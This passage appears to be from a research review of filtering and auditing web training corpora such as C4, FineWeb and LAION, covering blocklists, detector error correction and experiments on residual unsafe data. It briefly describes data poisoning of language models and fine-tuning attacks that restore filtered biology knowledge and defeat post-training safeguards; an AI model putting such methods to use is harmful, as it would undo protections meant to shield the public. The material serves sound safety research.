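
### Publishing what a filter removed

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to filter web data. They also want dataset builders to report which websites the text came from, check it for benchmark items, measure its biases and give users a place to report problems. Users can report problems with C4 on the group's own discussion page. The group expected C4 to contain personal and copyrighted text but left measuring or removing it to others.

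Dodge and colleagues' most useful recommendation for auditors is to document the excluded data. An auditor with only the final version of C4 could have found pages from Stormfront, but not a page about infant care that had been removed. Dodge and colleagues made the removed pages available by publishing a version of C4 with only the blocklist filter switched off. This takes little extra storage by the standards of web datasets, as the blocklisted pages add 75 GB to C4's 305 GB.

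An auditor could use both versions to estimate the blocklist's precision and recall. The auditor would label a random sample from the version without the blocklist and check which of those pages are also in C4. The share of harmful pages that are missing from C4 is the blocklist's recall, and the share of missing pages that are harmful is its precision. Dodge and colleagues sampled only the missing pages, so their results concern precision. Auditors could not run the same experiment on LAION-5B because LAION had not kept the unfiltered data.

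RedPajama v2 is a collection of text from 84 Common Crawl snapshots. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes it as unfiltered, with each document carrying labels from the rules of C4 and several other datasets. Users can choose which rules to apply and inspect what each one removes.

Publishing the excluded text also publishes whatever the filter correctly caught. For C4, this included pornography and hate speech, but they were already in Common Crawl's public archive, so republishing them made little difference. Publishing CSAM would be illegal, and LAION took care not to reveal even which links led to illegal material. In such cases, a dataset builder could give the excluded material to an auditor legally permitted to see it, or publish only counts by topic and source.

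### Whether later builders kept the blocklist

The multilingual version of C4, mC4, kept the blocklist but dropped the rule about punctuation at the end of lines because it does not work in every language, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*. The developers of Lucie, an open multilingual model, applied C4's rules to part of their web text, including the removal of documents with toxic words (*The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset*, 2025).

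Others wrote their own lists. *Fietje* (2024) describes a Dutch model whose training data excludes every document containing a word from a deliberately strict list, including "zak", which is an insult but also the ordinary Dutch word for a bag. The stated reason is that Fietje continues the training of an existing model, so text quality matters more than complete coverage. Planned future versions would combine a refined list with classifiers or a statistical measure of how unusual a text is.

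The blocklist for *WanJuan-CC* (2024), a large English web dataset, has 36,289 entries, many times as many as C4's, even though the developers tried to leave out words that would remove too many pages. To catch what the word list would miss, they added a list of 13 million unsafe sites and two classifiers, one for toxic text and one for pornography.

RefinedWeb, the web dataset behind the Falcon language models, does not filter pages by matching words in their text. Its paper says that rules like C4's can easily block medical and legal pages. The paper also cites Dodge and colleagues in explaining the aim of avoiding new biases, which is why RefinedWeb uses classifiers only to detect languages. It filters pages by URL instead, using a list of 4.6 million blocked sites and a score for suspicious words in the URL. A medical page is therefore no longer removed for words in its text, though it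 can still be removed for words in its URL. Hateful pages on ordinary sites will pass, because the URL filter targets adult and fraudulent sites.

FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token dataset from Hugging Face, also uses a list of blocked sites to remove adult content. Its developers tested C4's cleaning rules, some singly and others only in combination, to see which improved a model, but they don't include C4's word blocklist among the rules they list or explain its omission. They knew the arguments about it, since Colin Raffel, who led the work on C4, and Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the Dodge study, both worked on FineWeb.

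The FineWeb experiment suggests that the blocklist was not needed for the purpose Raffel originally gave. Models trained on FineWeb's version of the 2019 crawl, filtered with C4's other rules but not the blocklist, matched models trained on C4 on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. The comparison isn't clean, because FineWeb also extracts text and removes duplicates differently, and it had already excluded the blocked sites. But if removing a fifth of the text for containing a listed word had made the rest much better, the models trained on C4 should have scored higher.

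Replacing the word list does not necessarily solve the problem that Dodge and colleagues found. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) notes that lists of pornographic sites miss other kinds of toxic text, and that blocking pornography also removes some text in African American English and about LGBTQ people. Dolma, another open dataset, uses classifiers trained to recognise hate speech and sexual content. Many toxicity classifiers that developers have used are commercial products whose workings outsiders can't inspect, whereas anyone can read C4's blocklist and see why it removed a page.

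## Text searched and scored by machine

An auditor can read a few thousand web pages, but C4 has 365 million. To find out how much harmful text or personal data a whole corpus contains, auditors use software that searches for particular words or scores each page with a classifier. Such audits usually report a flagged rate, the share of pages the software picked out, which can be much higher or lower than the share that is really harmful.

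### Searching with a full-text index

Reading terabytes of text for every query would take hours, so auditors first build an index, usually an inverted index. Like the index at the back of a book, it lists where each word appears, by document and by position within the document. To find a phrase, the software looks up each word, keeps the documents that contain all of them and checks whether the words' positions are consecutive.

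Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, built such an index for the training data of a Swiss language model. They used Elasticsearch, a common search program, to index the German, French, Italian and Swiss German parts of FineWeb-2, a multilingual counterpart to FineWeb. The model's developers had already filtered this text. In a test on 363 GB of FineWeb, indexing took eight to nine hours, and the index was 1.7 times as large as the text. Most searches took a fraction of a second, but searches that tolerate misspellings averaged 3.5 seconds on the German text.

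*Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index of 5 trillion tokens that can count a phrase of any length, and *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reduces the index to 44% of the size of the text. Both find only exact strings, while *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) also matches words similar in meaning to those in the query.

An index reliably finds text that an auditor can quote. When Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched for random passages from the Swiss German corpus, they found at least 98.7% of them, whatever the length. But recall for a topic is unknown, because the search misses an unknown number of pages that make the same point in other words.

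Searches also return pages that use the words for another purpose. Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched part of a FineWeb selection of educational pages for "vaccines cause autism". The top results included sites that make this claim, but also reports of court rulings against it and a parenting site that denies it. A search for a rude German phrase returned a joke encyclopaedia and a shop selling a mug.

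*Apertus* (2025), a paper on the Swiss model, reports that the model's developers did not apply their toxicity filter to FineWeb-Edu because they considered the educational selection a filter in itself. A toxicity filter would probably have passed politely worded medical misinformation anyway.

The index report gives hit counts for lists of slurs and curses, such as an average of 7,590 per German entry, but no rate of harmful pages, and nobody judged whether the hits were harmful. The counts may also be capped, because Elasticsearch by default stops counting at 10,000 hits and all the averages are below that.

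Altemir Marinas and colleagues object that earlier audits used only samples, which can miss rare clusters of harmful text. They are right about rare items. A search index can find a passage that occurs once in a billion pages, if someone guesses its wording. But when harmful text appears on a few per cent of pages, a random sample of a million pages measures that rate with a margin of error of only about 0.03 percentage points, and the detector's mistakes are a much larger source of error.

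### Counting personal data

Searching works best for items with a fixed format. C4 had no filter for personal data, and *What's In My Big Data?* shows how much of it remains. Its team searched ten corpora for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet), using patterns of characters instead of particular words. To estimate the true number of each type in each corpus, they inspected up to 100 matches and multiplied the total number of matches by the share that was correct.

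A search for phone numbers in C4 found 21.4 million matches. Of the matches inspected, 92% were real phone numbers, which gives an estimate of 19.7 million. In LAION's English captions, the search found 14.7 million matches, but only 7% of those inspected were real, which gives an estimate of one million. The rate was low because the search pattern also matches other long numbers, such as property IDs. C4 also contains about 7.6 million email addresses.

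This method removes false alarms but does not add the items the patterns missed, and the team did not estimate how many there were. The totals are therefore best read as minimums for correctly formatted items. They include the numbers and addresses of companies and government offices, but leave out names, home addresses and medical details, which have no fixed format.

### What classifiers recognise

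A classifier learns from labelled examples, so it needs no search terms. It can flag a hateful page that contains no slurs, but it tends to miss pages that differ from its examples. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) describes HateBERT as a language model retrained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues tested it in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) on web pages with five kinds of harmful content. Its recall was 29%, rising to 78% after further training on similar pages.

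The first large audit of this kind compared three detectors. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, took a random 1% of the files in a Common Crawl snapshot from late 2020 and filtered them by language, which left 5.8 million pages. They measured hate speech in three ways:

- **DELIMIT**, a neural network trained on social media posts, flagged 5.24% of the pages.
- **HateSonar**, a simpler statistical model trained on tweets and web forums, flagged 4.02%.
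- **A list of hateful words and phrases** flagged 6.38%, counting only pages with at least three matches.

The detectors flagged different kinds of pages, so their similar rates do not confirm one another. The word list found racial slurs, while HateSonar also found debates about racial supremacy. Many of the pages DELIMIT flagged were pornography that mentioned violence against ethnic groups. The word list's rate also depends on its threshold of three matches. It would have been 17.8% with a threshold of one and 1.2% with a threshold of ten.

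The share of pages flagged for sexual content varied in the same way, from 2.36% when the threshold was one listed word to 0.73% when it was ten. Luccioni and Viviano looked at some flagged pages but did not report what share were flagged correctly, and they did not check unflagged pages. The study therefore gives neither precision nor recall.

They also tested a common quality filter, which ranks pages by how closely their language resembles a high-quality source such as Wikipedia. Pages with ten or more sexual words made up 0.08% of the best-ranked third and 1.98% of the worst-ranked third. But DELIMIT flagged slightly more hate speech in the best third (5.77%) than in the worst (5.66%). A filter that removes badly written text therefore removes much of the pornography but not well-written hate speech.

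### From a flagged rate to a true rate

A flagged rate includes harmless pages that the detector flagged by mistake and leaves out harmful ones that it missed. Correcting for both errors requires the detector's specificity, the share of harmless items that it correctly passes. It also requires the recall, which medical statisticians call sensitivity. The two errors combine as follows:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

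Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a paper from 1978, and use it to correct antibody surveys, as in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021).

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, and it flags 2% of a million pages. The true rate of harmful pages is (0.02 − 0.01) ÷ (0.80 − 0.01), or about 1.3%. That is about 12,700 harmful pages, of which the detector catches about 10,100 and misses about 2,500. The other 9,900 or so flagged pages are harmless.

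If the specificity is 98%, the same flagged rate gives a true rate of zero, because such a detector would flag 2% of the pages even if none were harmful. If the specificity is lower still, the result is negative, which *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) calls meaningless as a prevalence. A negative result usually means that the specificity was measured on the wrong kind of material.

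A classifier's specificity matters less when the content it looks for is common. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a classifier flagged security flaws in 26.1% of the AI agent add-ons it examined. Its specificity was only 94.2%, but the corrected rate was 26.5% because false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled out.

Harmful text is typically so rare on the web that an auditor has to know a detector's false-alarm rate to within a fraction of a percentage point. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 1% to within 0.2 points takes about 9,500 hand-labelled harmless pages. Labelling more pages to test the detector can therefore improve an estimate of how much harmful text a dataset contains more than running the detector on another million pages.

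The correction doesn't work for a detector that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic check on conversations with AI agents that missed about four in five types of failure and, on one set, flagged none. A rate near zero from such a detector gives almost no information about the true rate.

### Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb under one detector

Mendu and colleagues used the same prompt to have OpenAI's GPT-4o classify a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. For each kind of harm, the model labeled a page safe, "topical" or "toxic". Topical pages discuss a harm, as a news report or medical advice might, while toxic pages promote it.

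| Flagged pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: ideological harm, such as misinformation | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Toxic, total | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Topical, total | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

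Two experts at Microsoft, where the authors work, labelled 491 pages by hand to test the prompt. For toxic pages overall, its precision was 87% and its recall 79%. It did worse on some categories, with 59% precision for self-inflicted harm and 57% recall for ideological harm. It often failed to distinguish promoting hatred from reporting it.

Mendu and colleagues do not report the prompt's specificity, but it can be roughly estimated from their counts. The experts assigned 167 toxic labels. If no page had two of them, the prompt wrongly flagged about 20 of the 324 other pages, a specificity of 94%. Specificity must be higher on the ordinary pages in C4, at least about 98%, because only 2.1% of the corpus was flagged at all.

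The test pages were harder to classify than ordinary ones. Mendu and colleagues chose most of them from about 50,000 candidates that GPT-4o had picked out of a million pages with a broader prompt, so many of the harmless ones were borderline. This selection probably also makes the recall look too high, since harmful pages that GPT-4o missed in the first step had little chance of entering the test.

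With a recall of 79%, the true rate for C4 is 1.4% at a specificity of 99% and 2.5% at 99.9%. The same assumptions give 3.7% and 4.8% for FineWeb.

The result also depends heavily on which model runs the prompt. Recall fell to 55% with Google's Gemini 2 Flash and to 3% with a version of DeepSeek's R1, which is unsurprising because the prompt had been tuned on GPT-4o. The R1 version flagged about one-fifteenth as many test pages as GPT-4o, so an audit that relied on it could have made all three corpora look almost clean.

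### Hateful captions in LAION

In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) asked whether LAION's captions became more hateful as the dataset grew. They sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. They used Pysentimiento, an openly available classifier, to score each caption for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. The share of captions scoring above 0.5 for hateful speech was 0.298% in the LAION-400M sample and 0.344% in the LAION-2B-en sample.

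The paper describes this as an increase of nearly 12%, which compares the top of one confidence interval with the bottom of the other. The rates themselves differ by 15%. Applied to the full datasets, these rates correspond to about 1.2 million and 8 million captions.

Birhane and colleagues suggest two causes. LAION may have drawn on poorer parts of Common Crawl for the larger dataset, and it had lowered its CLIP similarity threshold from 0.3 to 0.28.

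They do not report a hand check of the classifier on captions, and some of their examples raise doubts about its accuracy. A political headline about government spending on illegal immigrants scored 0.90 for hate, and two pornographic captions scored higher. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) also found that many of the high hate scores were for sexual content. Part of the increase could therefore be pornography rather than hate speech.

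The direction of the change is more reliable than its size. If the classifier makes the same errors on both datasets, the false alarms cancel out when one rate is subtracted from the other:

difference in flagged rates = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × difference in true rates

The dataset with the higher flagged rate then also has the higher true rate, as long as the classifier does better than chance. But the percentage increase can be very inaccurate. If the classifier's specificity were 99.8%, hateful captions would have become 47% more common rather than 15%. At 99.7%, the estimated number of hateful captions in LAION-400M would be zero.

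### Audits from 2026

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) audited a classifier and found many false alarms. The classifier had rated the documents in a pool of 1.15 trillion tokens from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe), and 4.7% of them scored 3 or more, which the study treats as harmful. When the researchers had a sample rated again, 85% of the documents that had scored 3 received a lower score, which put them below the study's threshold for harm.

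If nearly all the flagged documents had a score of 3, only about 0.7% of the pool would be both flagged and harmful. The researchers did not recheck documents with lower scores and acknowledge that their audit does not measure what the classifier missed.

In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that merges frequent sequences of characters into single tokens, to samples from 11 open Chinese corpora and six Common Crawl snapshots from 2021 to 2026. A phrase that spam sites repeat often enough becomes a token, so the auditors can notice it without choosing search terms in advance, even if they have never seen it before.

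They found widespread but uneven pollution in the open corpora, and high and changing levels in the Chinese web pages. The method suits slang and coded advertising, which change too quickly for a fixed word list. But it depends on repetition, so it is unlikely to find a harmful document that occurs only once.

### Why the rates disagree

The published rates for the same source can differ by a factor of 20 or more:

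| Source | Audit | What the detector flags | Flagged rate | Human check of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Luccioni and Viviano | Pages with hate speech | 4.0–6.4% | Examples only |
| Common Crawl | Mendu and colleagues | Pages promoting hate or violence | 0.2% | 491 pages |
| C4 | Mendu and colleagues | Pages promoting any of five harms | 2.1% | 491 pages |
| C4 | *What's In My Big Data?* | Documents with at least one toxic sentence | 5.75% | None reported |
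| LAION-2B-en | *What's In My Big Data?* | Captions with at least one toxic sentence | 1.09% | None reported |
| LAION-2B-en | Birhane and colleagues (2023) | Captions with a hate score above 0.5 | 0.34% | None reported |

Definitions probably explain most of the gap for Common Crawl. Mendu and colleagues count only pages that promote hatred, which gives 0.2%. Adding the topical pages raises their figure to 1.4%, still well below 4%. The prompt's recall for this category is 61%, so correcting for missed pages would raise 0.2% to only about 0.3%, too little to explain the rest of the gap. The older detectors flagged some pornography and debates about race as hate speech. The two studies are much closer on sexual content, which is easier to define. One found 2.2% and the other between 0.7% and 2.4%.

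Results also depend on the threshold, as Luccioni and Viviano's word list showed, and on the unit of text being scored. *What's In My Big Data?* applied its classifier, trained on text from Wikipedia and Twitter, to each sentence and counted a document as toxic if any sentence was flagged, so longer documents were more likely to be counted.

The word list had its highest rate, 17%, in peS2o, a collection of scientific papers. The classifier flagged 10.5% of papers in S2ORC, another such collection, compared with 5.75% of pages in C4 and 1.09% of captions in LAION. The order was reversed when flagged items were counted per million tokens, with about 850 captions in LAION, 140 pages in C4 and 20 papers in S2ORC.

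Counts by website, like the Washington Post's for C4, are different again, because a flagged site may contribute one page or many thousands.

A low rate can also reflect the choice of word list. The list in *What's In My Big Data?* matched almost nothing in C4, largely because the blocklist had already removed pages with many of the same words. C4 contains 47 mentions of the list's general offensive terms but 158,000 of its potentially offensive terms for minorities, so the blocklist evidently covered ordinary obscenities much better than slurs.

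### Whether newer corpora are cleaner than C4

Mendu and colleagues provide the best like-for-like comparison, and by their measure FineWeb's toxic rate is nearly twice C4's. They attribute the reduced toxicity of both datasets to keyword filters, but FineWeb apparently does not use C4's word blocklist. This may be one reason FineWeb has more sexual pages than C4, though still fewer than Common Crawl.

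About two-thirds of the gap comes from self-inflicted harm, the category with the lowest precision. Most of its toxic pages concern extreme dieting or suicidal thoughts, and a different judge might consider some of the dieting pages harmless. FineWeb also has more topical pages, which the prompt sometimes mislabels as toxic. These errors could explain the whole gap only if the prompt mislabelled about a third of the topical pages in both datasets, and on the test pages it seems to have mislabelled at most about a tenth. FineWeb therefore probably contains a larger share of toxic pages, though perhaps not twice as large.

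Whether RedPajama or C4 appears more toxic depends on the measure. The sentence classifier in *What's In My Big Data?* flagged 10.3% of the documents in RedPajama, a 2023 corpus that includes C4, and 5.75% of those in C4 itself. But RedPajama's documents are on average more than twice as long, and it has about 94 flagged documents per million tokens to C4's 137. Long documents raise the percentage because they have more sentences that could be flagged, but they lower the rate per token because a document counts only once however many toxic sentences it contains.

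Choosing sources by hand does not guarantee a cleaner corpus either. The BabyLM competition asks researchers to train language models on a corpus of at most 100 million words, meant to suit a child. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), a later analysis found this corpus more toxic and hateful than the data used to train BERT, a much larger model from 2018. The organisers have since released a detoxified version.

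## Experiments on whether a small residue matters

Auditors can count the abuse images or toxic pages in a dataset, but measuring their effect on a model takes an experiment. Researchers have to train the same model several times, vary only the amount of unwanted data, and compare the results. A few groups have done this with legal images and with text. Doing so with abuse images would be a crime almost everywhere.

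### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early image generator trained on part of LAION-5B, could produce CSAM. Thiel told Hendrix that this part was broad and included the images that LAION's classifier had scored as sexual. Most of the abuse images he found were in that sexual category.

The model could have learned to do this directly from abuse images. It could also have learned what sexual images look like from legal pornography and what children look like from ordinary photographs, and then combined the two. Thiel lists all three kinds of picture as factors and calls such models "really good at combining concepts".

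Combination was probably the main cause. LAION-5B has about 175 million links with a high unsafe score, but only 2,236 that matched lists of known abuse images. Even if the true number of abuse images were ten times higher, there would be only about one for every 8,000 sexual images. A model trained without any of them could probably still have combined the two subjects. But the abuse images may have contributed too, because some appeared in the dataset up to eight times, and repetition generally strengthens what a model learns from a picture.

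The images people later made with Stable Diffusion 1.5 are weak evidence either way. Thiel thought there were probably thousands of models derived from it. Many users had trained these models further on explicit pictures, and some used add-ons that make people look younger. The later training may have contributed more than LAION-5B to an abuse image from one of these models.

Settling the question would require training the model with and without the abuse images and testing whether each version could produce CSAM. Thiel said in 2023 that the material's effect on the model's training still needed to be studied. His account supports the claim that the model was trained on a dataset containing abuse images and could produce new ones, but not that it needed the images in the dataset to do so.

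If a model can generate abuse images by combining what it learned from pornography with what it learned from pictures of children, deleting every abuse image from the dataset will not remove that ability. The developer also has to exclude either pornography or pictures of children. Thiel suggested both as options for rebuilding LAION-5B.

### A controlled experiment with legal images

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained an image generator with 1.2 billion parameters on several versions of a collection of about 8 million pictures, changing only the share of unsafe ones. A picture counted as unsafe if a classifier called LlavaGuard put it in one of nine categories, such as nudity, violence, weapons or self-harm. LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 pictures in the original collection, or 1.2%. The researchers removed these for the 0% version and added duplicates of them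 for the 5% and 9.6% versions.

They then gave each model 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones, meant to elicit unsafe images, and ran LlavaGuard on the results:

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Harmless prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

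Increasing the share of unsafe images in the training data from zero to 1.2% raised the rate of unsafe outputs by four percentage points, while increasing it from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. Harmless prompts produced about 1% unsafe images whatever the training data. A model with 3.6 billion parameters gave similar results, with unsafe output rates of 16.3% at zero contamination and 19.7% at 1.2%.

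Training involves chance, so Friedrich and colleagues trained both the 0% and 1.2% versions with five random seeds each, then generated images with five seeds for each model. The average rates were 17.7% and 21.8%, respectively. Some of the 25 results per version may be duplicates, because the first row and first column of each version's published grid contain the same five numbers. But the highest result at zero contamination (20.1%) is below the lowest at 1.2% (20.6%), so the difference is very probably real.

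The title *No Safe Dose* overstates the results. The researchers trained only one model at the lowest contamination level above zero, 0.6%. Its unsafe rate on a subset of the prompts was 18.4%, between the rates of the 0% and 1.2% models trained with the same seed. But the averages for the five models at zero contamination ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%, so one model at 18.4% is weak evidence that 0.6% contamination raises the rate. The abuse images matched in LAION-5B also made up a share of the dataset about 16,000 times smaller than 0.6%, which is too far below the tested levels to extrapolate.

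### Why the rate at zero is not zero

One possible explanation is that LlavaGuard missed unsafe images in the "0%" collection. Friedrich and colleagues tested this by keeping only images that four classifiers all labeled safe. This removed another 14.7% of the collection, but the unsafe rate fell only to 13.6%.

The pictures themselves had come from other image generators, so the researchers also trained a model on 1.5 million real photographs from MONET that LlavaGuard considered safe. Its unsafe rate was higher, at 23.1%. (This also provides an outside check on MONET. Its own safety scores put none of the photographs they had drawn above 0.5, but at least one of the four classifiers flagged 6.1% of them. The classifiers cover more than sexual content and make errors, so this is not the share that MONET's filters missed.)

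Part of the rate depends on the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers the image generator can use. The encoder was trained separately, so filtering the generator's training images does not affect it. When the researchers used SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to ignore unsafe concepts, the rate at zero contamination fell from 16.6% to 9.6%.

They attribute much of the remainder to the model's ability to combine safe elements into unsafe scenes. For example, a model can learn about people, knives and red liquid from three harmless pictures. This explanation is plausible, but they reached it mainly by ruling out others. If it is correct, the combination route for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is more plausible, but only by analogy, because they could not legally train or test on abuse images.

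Classifier errors probably also contribute. At zero contamination, the four classifiers flagged between 9.2% and 19.3% of the same outputs. LlavaGuard also flagged 33.5% of outputs a quarter of the way through training, twice the final rate, although the model had not been trained on any images that LlavaGuard classified as unsafe. The researchers mention elsewhere that distorted pictures can trigger the classifier.

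The effect of contamination differed between categories. Nudity, violence and sexual content accounted for 6.0 points of the 9.8-point difference between the 0% and 9.6% models. Weapons were the largest category among the original unsafe images, at 37.5%, but added only 0.8 points. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs examples to draw nudity or a wound, while hate or humiliation depends more on the context of a scene. Weapons may have added little because the model could already draw them. They made up 2.9% of outputs at zero contamination, perhaps because many pictures of weapons had passed as safe.

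Later training can undo much of the benefit of filtering. The researchers trained each model further on about 3,000 attractive pictures that all four classifiers labelled safe. The unsafe rate rose to 25.3% for the 0% model and 26.6% for the 1.2% model, which reduced the gap between them from 4.0 percentage points to 1.3. The researchers suspect the models had become better at producing realistic images, including unsafe ones.

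### Filtering biological knowledge from text

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering can keep a language model from learning a dangerous subject. Its relatively harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge was the set of facts covered by WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test about biology with possible military or terrorist uses.

Their filter started with a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from research papers on the subject. The strong version removed every document containing at least two of the terms, which amounted to 8.4% of 410 million web documents. A weaker version sent those documents to a classifier, which kept some of them.

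On a test set, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. Most of the test documents were research papers or rewritten versions of them. The test could not reveal relevant web pages that the blocklist had missed, because the ordinary web pages in it came from those the blocklist had already flagged. Precision on the web is probably much lower than 44%, because more than a third of the test documents were about the target subject.

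The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They removed WMDP-Bio questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, without seeing the question. They also used a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare the options. Guessing gives 25% in both:

| Training data | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General tests, average |
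|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strong filter, then weak filter for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering hardly affected the models' general ability. When the models rated each answer separately, the filtered ones scored about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that skill at multiple-choice tests explains some of the remaining lead, but the models may also have learned relevant facts from documents that passed the filter.

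To test how easily someone could restore the missing knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on 305 million tokens of text about the subject, in up to 10,000 steps. Safeguards that developers add after the main training typically fail within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted for much longer. However, the attack took only 17 hours on two graphics processors, so the need for computing power would not stop a determined attacker. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

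Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. The researchers had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 further questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when each question came with the abstract containing its answer. Circuit breaking, an additional training step that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text, largely prevented this, but no defence withstood the combination of further training and supplied text. Someone who can find the right text could also read it without a model, so the model may add little in such cases.

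*Deep Ignorance* is good evidence that an imperfect filter can remove most of the knowledge a test measures, at least in a model of this size. It does not show how much residue is tolerable, because the researchers compared several filters but did not vary the amount of missed text in a controlled way, and the filters' recall on ordinary web pages is unknown.

### Letting a known share through

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish. They treated Spanish as the unwanted knowledge and controlled the residue by leaving a known share of the Spanish text unlabelled, as if a classifier had missed it.

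With ordinary filtering, the model's Spanish improved quickly once a small share of the Spanish text got through. But by the paper's figures, even 1% of that text was about 7.2 million tokens, or roughly 1.5% of the filtered model's training data. Hazardous knowledge probably makes up a much smaller share of web data, even before filtering.

Shilov and colleagues compared filtering with a method they call selective gradient masking, which keeps the unwanted text but confines what the model learns from it:

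1. They reserve a small part of the network for Spanish.
2. Text labelled as Spanish can change only the reserved part.
3. The model learns from some of the English text with the reserved part switched off, so that the rest of the network works without it.
4. All other text, including the Spanish that the classifier "missed", can change the whole network.
5. After training, they set the reserved part to zero.

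The unlabelled Spanish mostly changes the part of the network that already handles Spanish, so it does less damage than one might expect. When 20% of the Spanish (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the final model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. A filter that caught 99% of the Spanish would have let through more than seven times as much as those 965,000 tokens.

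The group then tried to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The model kept more of this knowledge when only biology articles were filtered out than when articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment were filtered out too. It had evidently learned some biology from articles on neighbouring subjects. A filter can therefore remove every document in its target category and still leave some of the knowledge behind.

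Gradient masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter, but needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance. Both experiments used models that are tiny by current standards. The group measured how well these models predicted text and did not test whether they could help with anything dangerous. The group also expects that a model treated this way could still use information supplied in a prompt.

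### Number, proportion and repetition

If a dataset grows tenfold and the filter's recall stays the same, ten times as many unwanted items get through, but their proportion does not change. Whether this makes the model worse depends on whether the number of unwanted items matters or only their proportion.

Shilov and colleagues cite work by Souly and others on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to change a model's behaviour. The number of documents needed stayed roughly constant as models and datasets grew. If the same is true of hazardous text that filters miss, larger datasets need more accurate filters.

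Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the proportion matters for unsafe images. Each of their models processed 25.6 million images during training, so pictures from a smaller collection came up more often:

| Training images | Different unsafe images | Unsafe share | Times each image came up | Unsafe images processed, with repeats | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 3 | 310,000 | 20.6% |
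| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 26 | 310,000 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26 | 2.5 million | 26.2% |

Using an eighth as many different unsafe images didn't significantly change the unsafe rate as long as their share stayed at 1.2%. Putting the same 96,000 unsafe images into a smaller collection raised the rate considerably. But the model also processed unsafe images more times in total, so the comparison can't separate the effect of their larger share from the effect of processing them more often.

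To separate the effect of the proportion of unsafe images from that of their number, the researchers trained the 0.6% model for twice as long. Its unsafe rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. The 1.2% model, which was trained on about the same number of unsafe images, scored 20.0% on the same prompts. This suggests that proportion matters more, but a gap of 1.2 points between two single models could easily be due to chance.

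The findings on poisoning and on unsafe images do not necessarily conflict. An attacker can write poisoned documents that all contain the same unusual association, which nothing else in the dataset contradicts. Unsafe images are varied, and when a prompt could produce either a safe or an unsafe image, the safe images in the dataset also influence what the model draws. A specific scientific fact may be more like the poisoned documents, in which case the number of times it appears would matter more than its share of the dataset, but none of these experiments tests this.

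Repetition had a limited effect on self-harm images, however. The original collection in *No Safe Dose* contained only about 200 pictures of self-harm, and the researchers duplicated each one several hundred times for the 9.6% version. Self-harm rose from 0.2% to 0.6% of outputs. For private data, the more important effect of repetition is memorisation. Friedrich and colleagues note that earlier studies showed image generators can memorise individual training pictures and reproduce them. Reproducing a family photograph or a scanned passport could do harm even if the picture had no effect on the average output.

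### How the answer depends on the harm

Abuse images left in a dataset are harmful and unacceptable even if experiments show no effect on the model. Each one records a crime against a real child, and everyone who downloads the dataset's images makes another copy.

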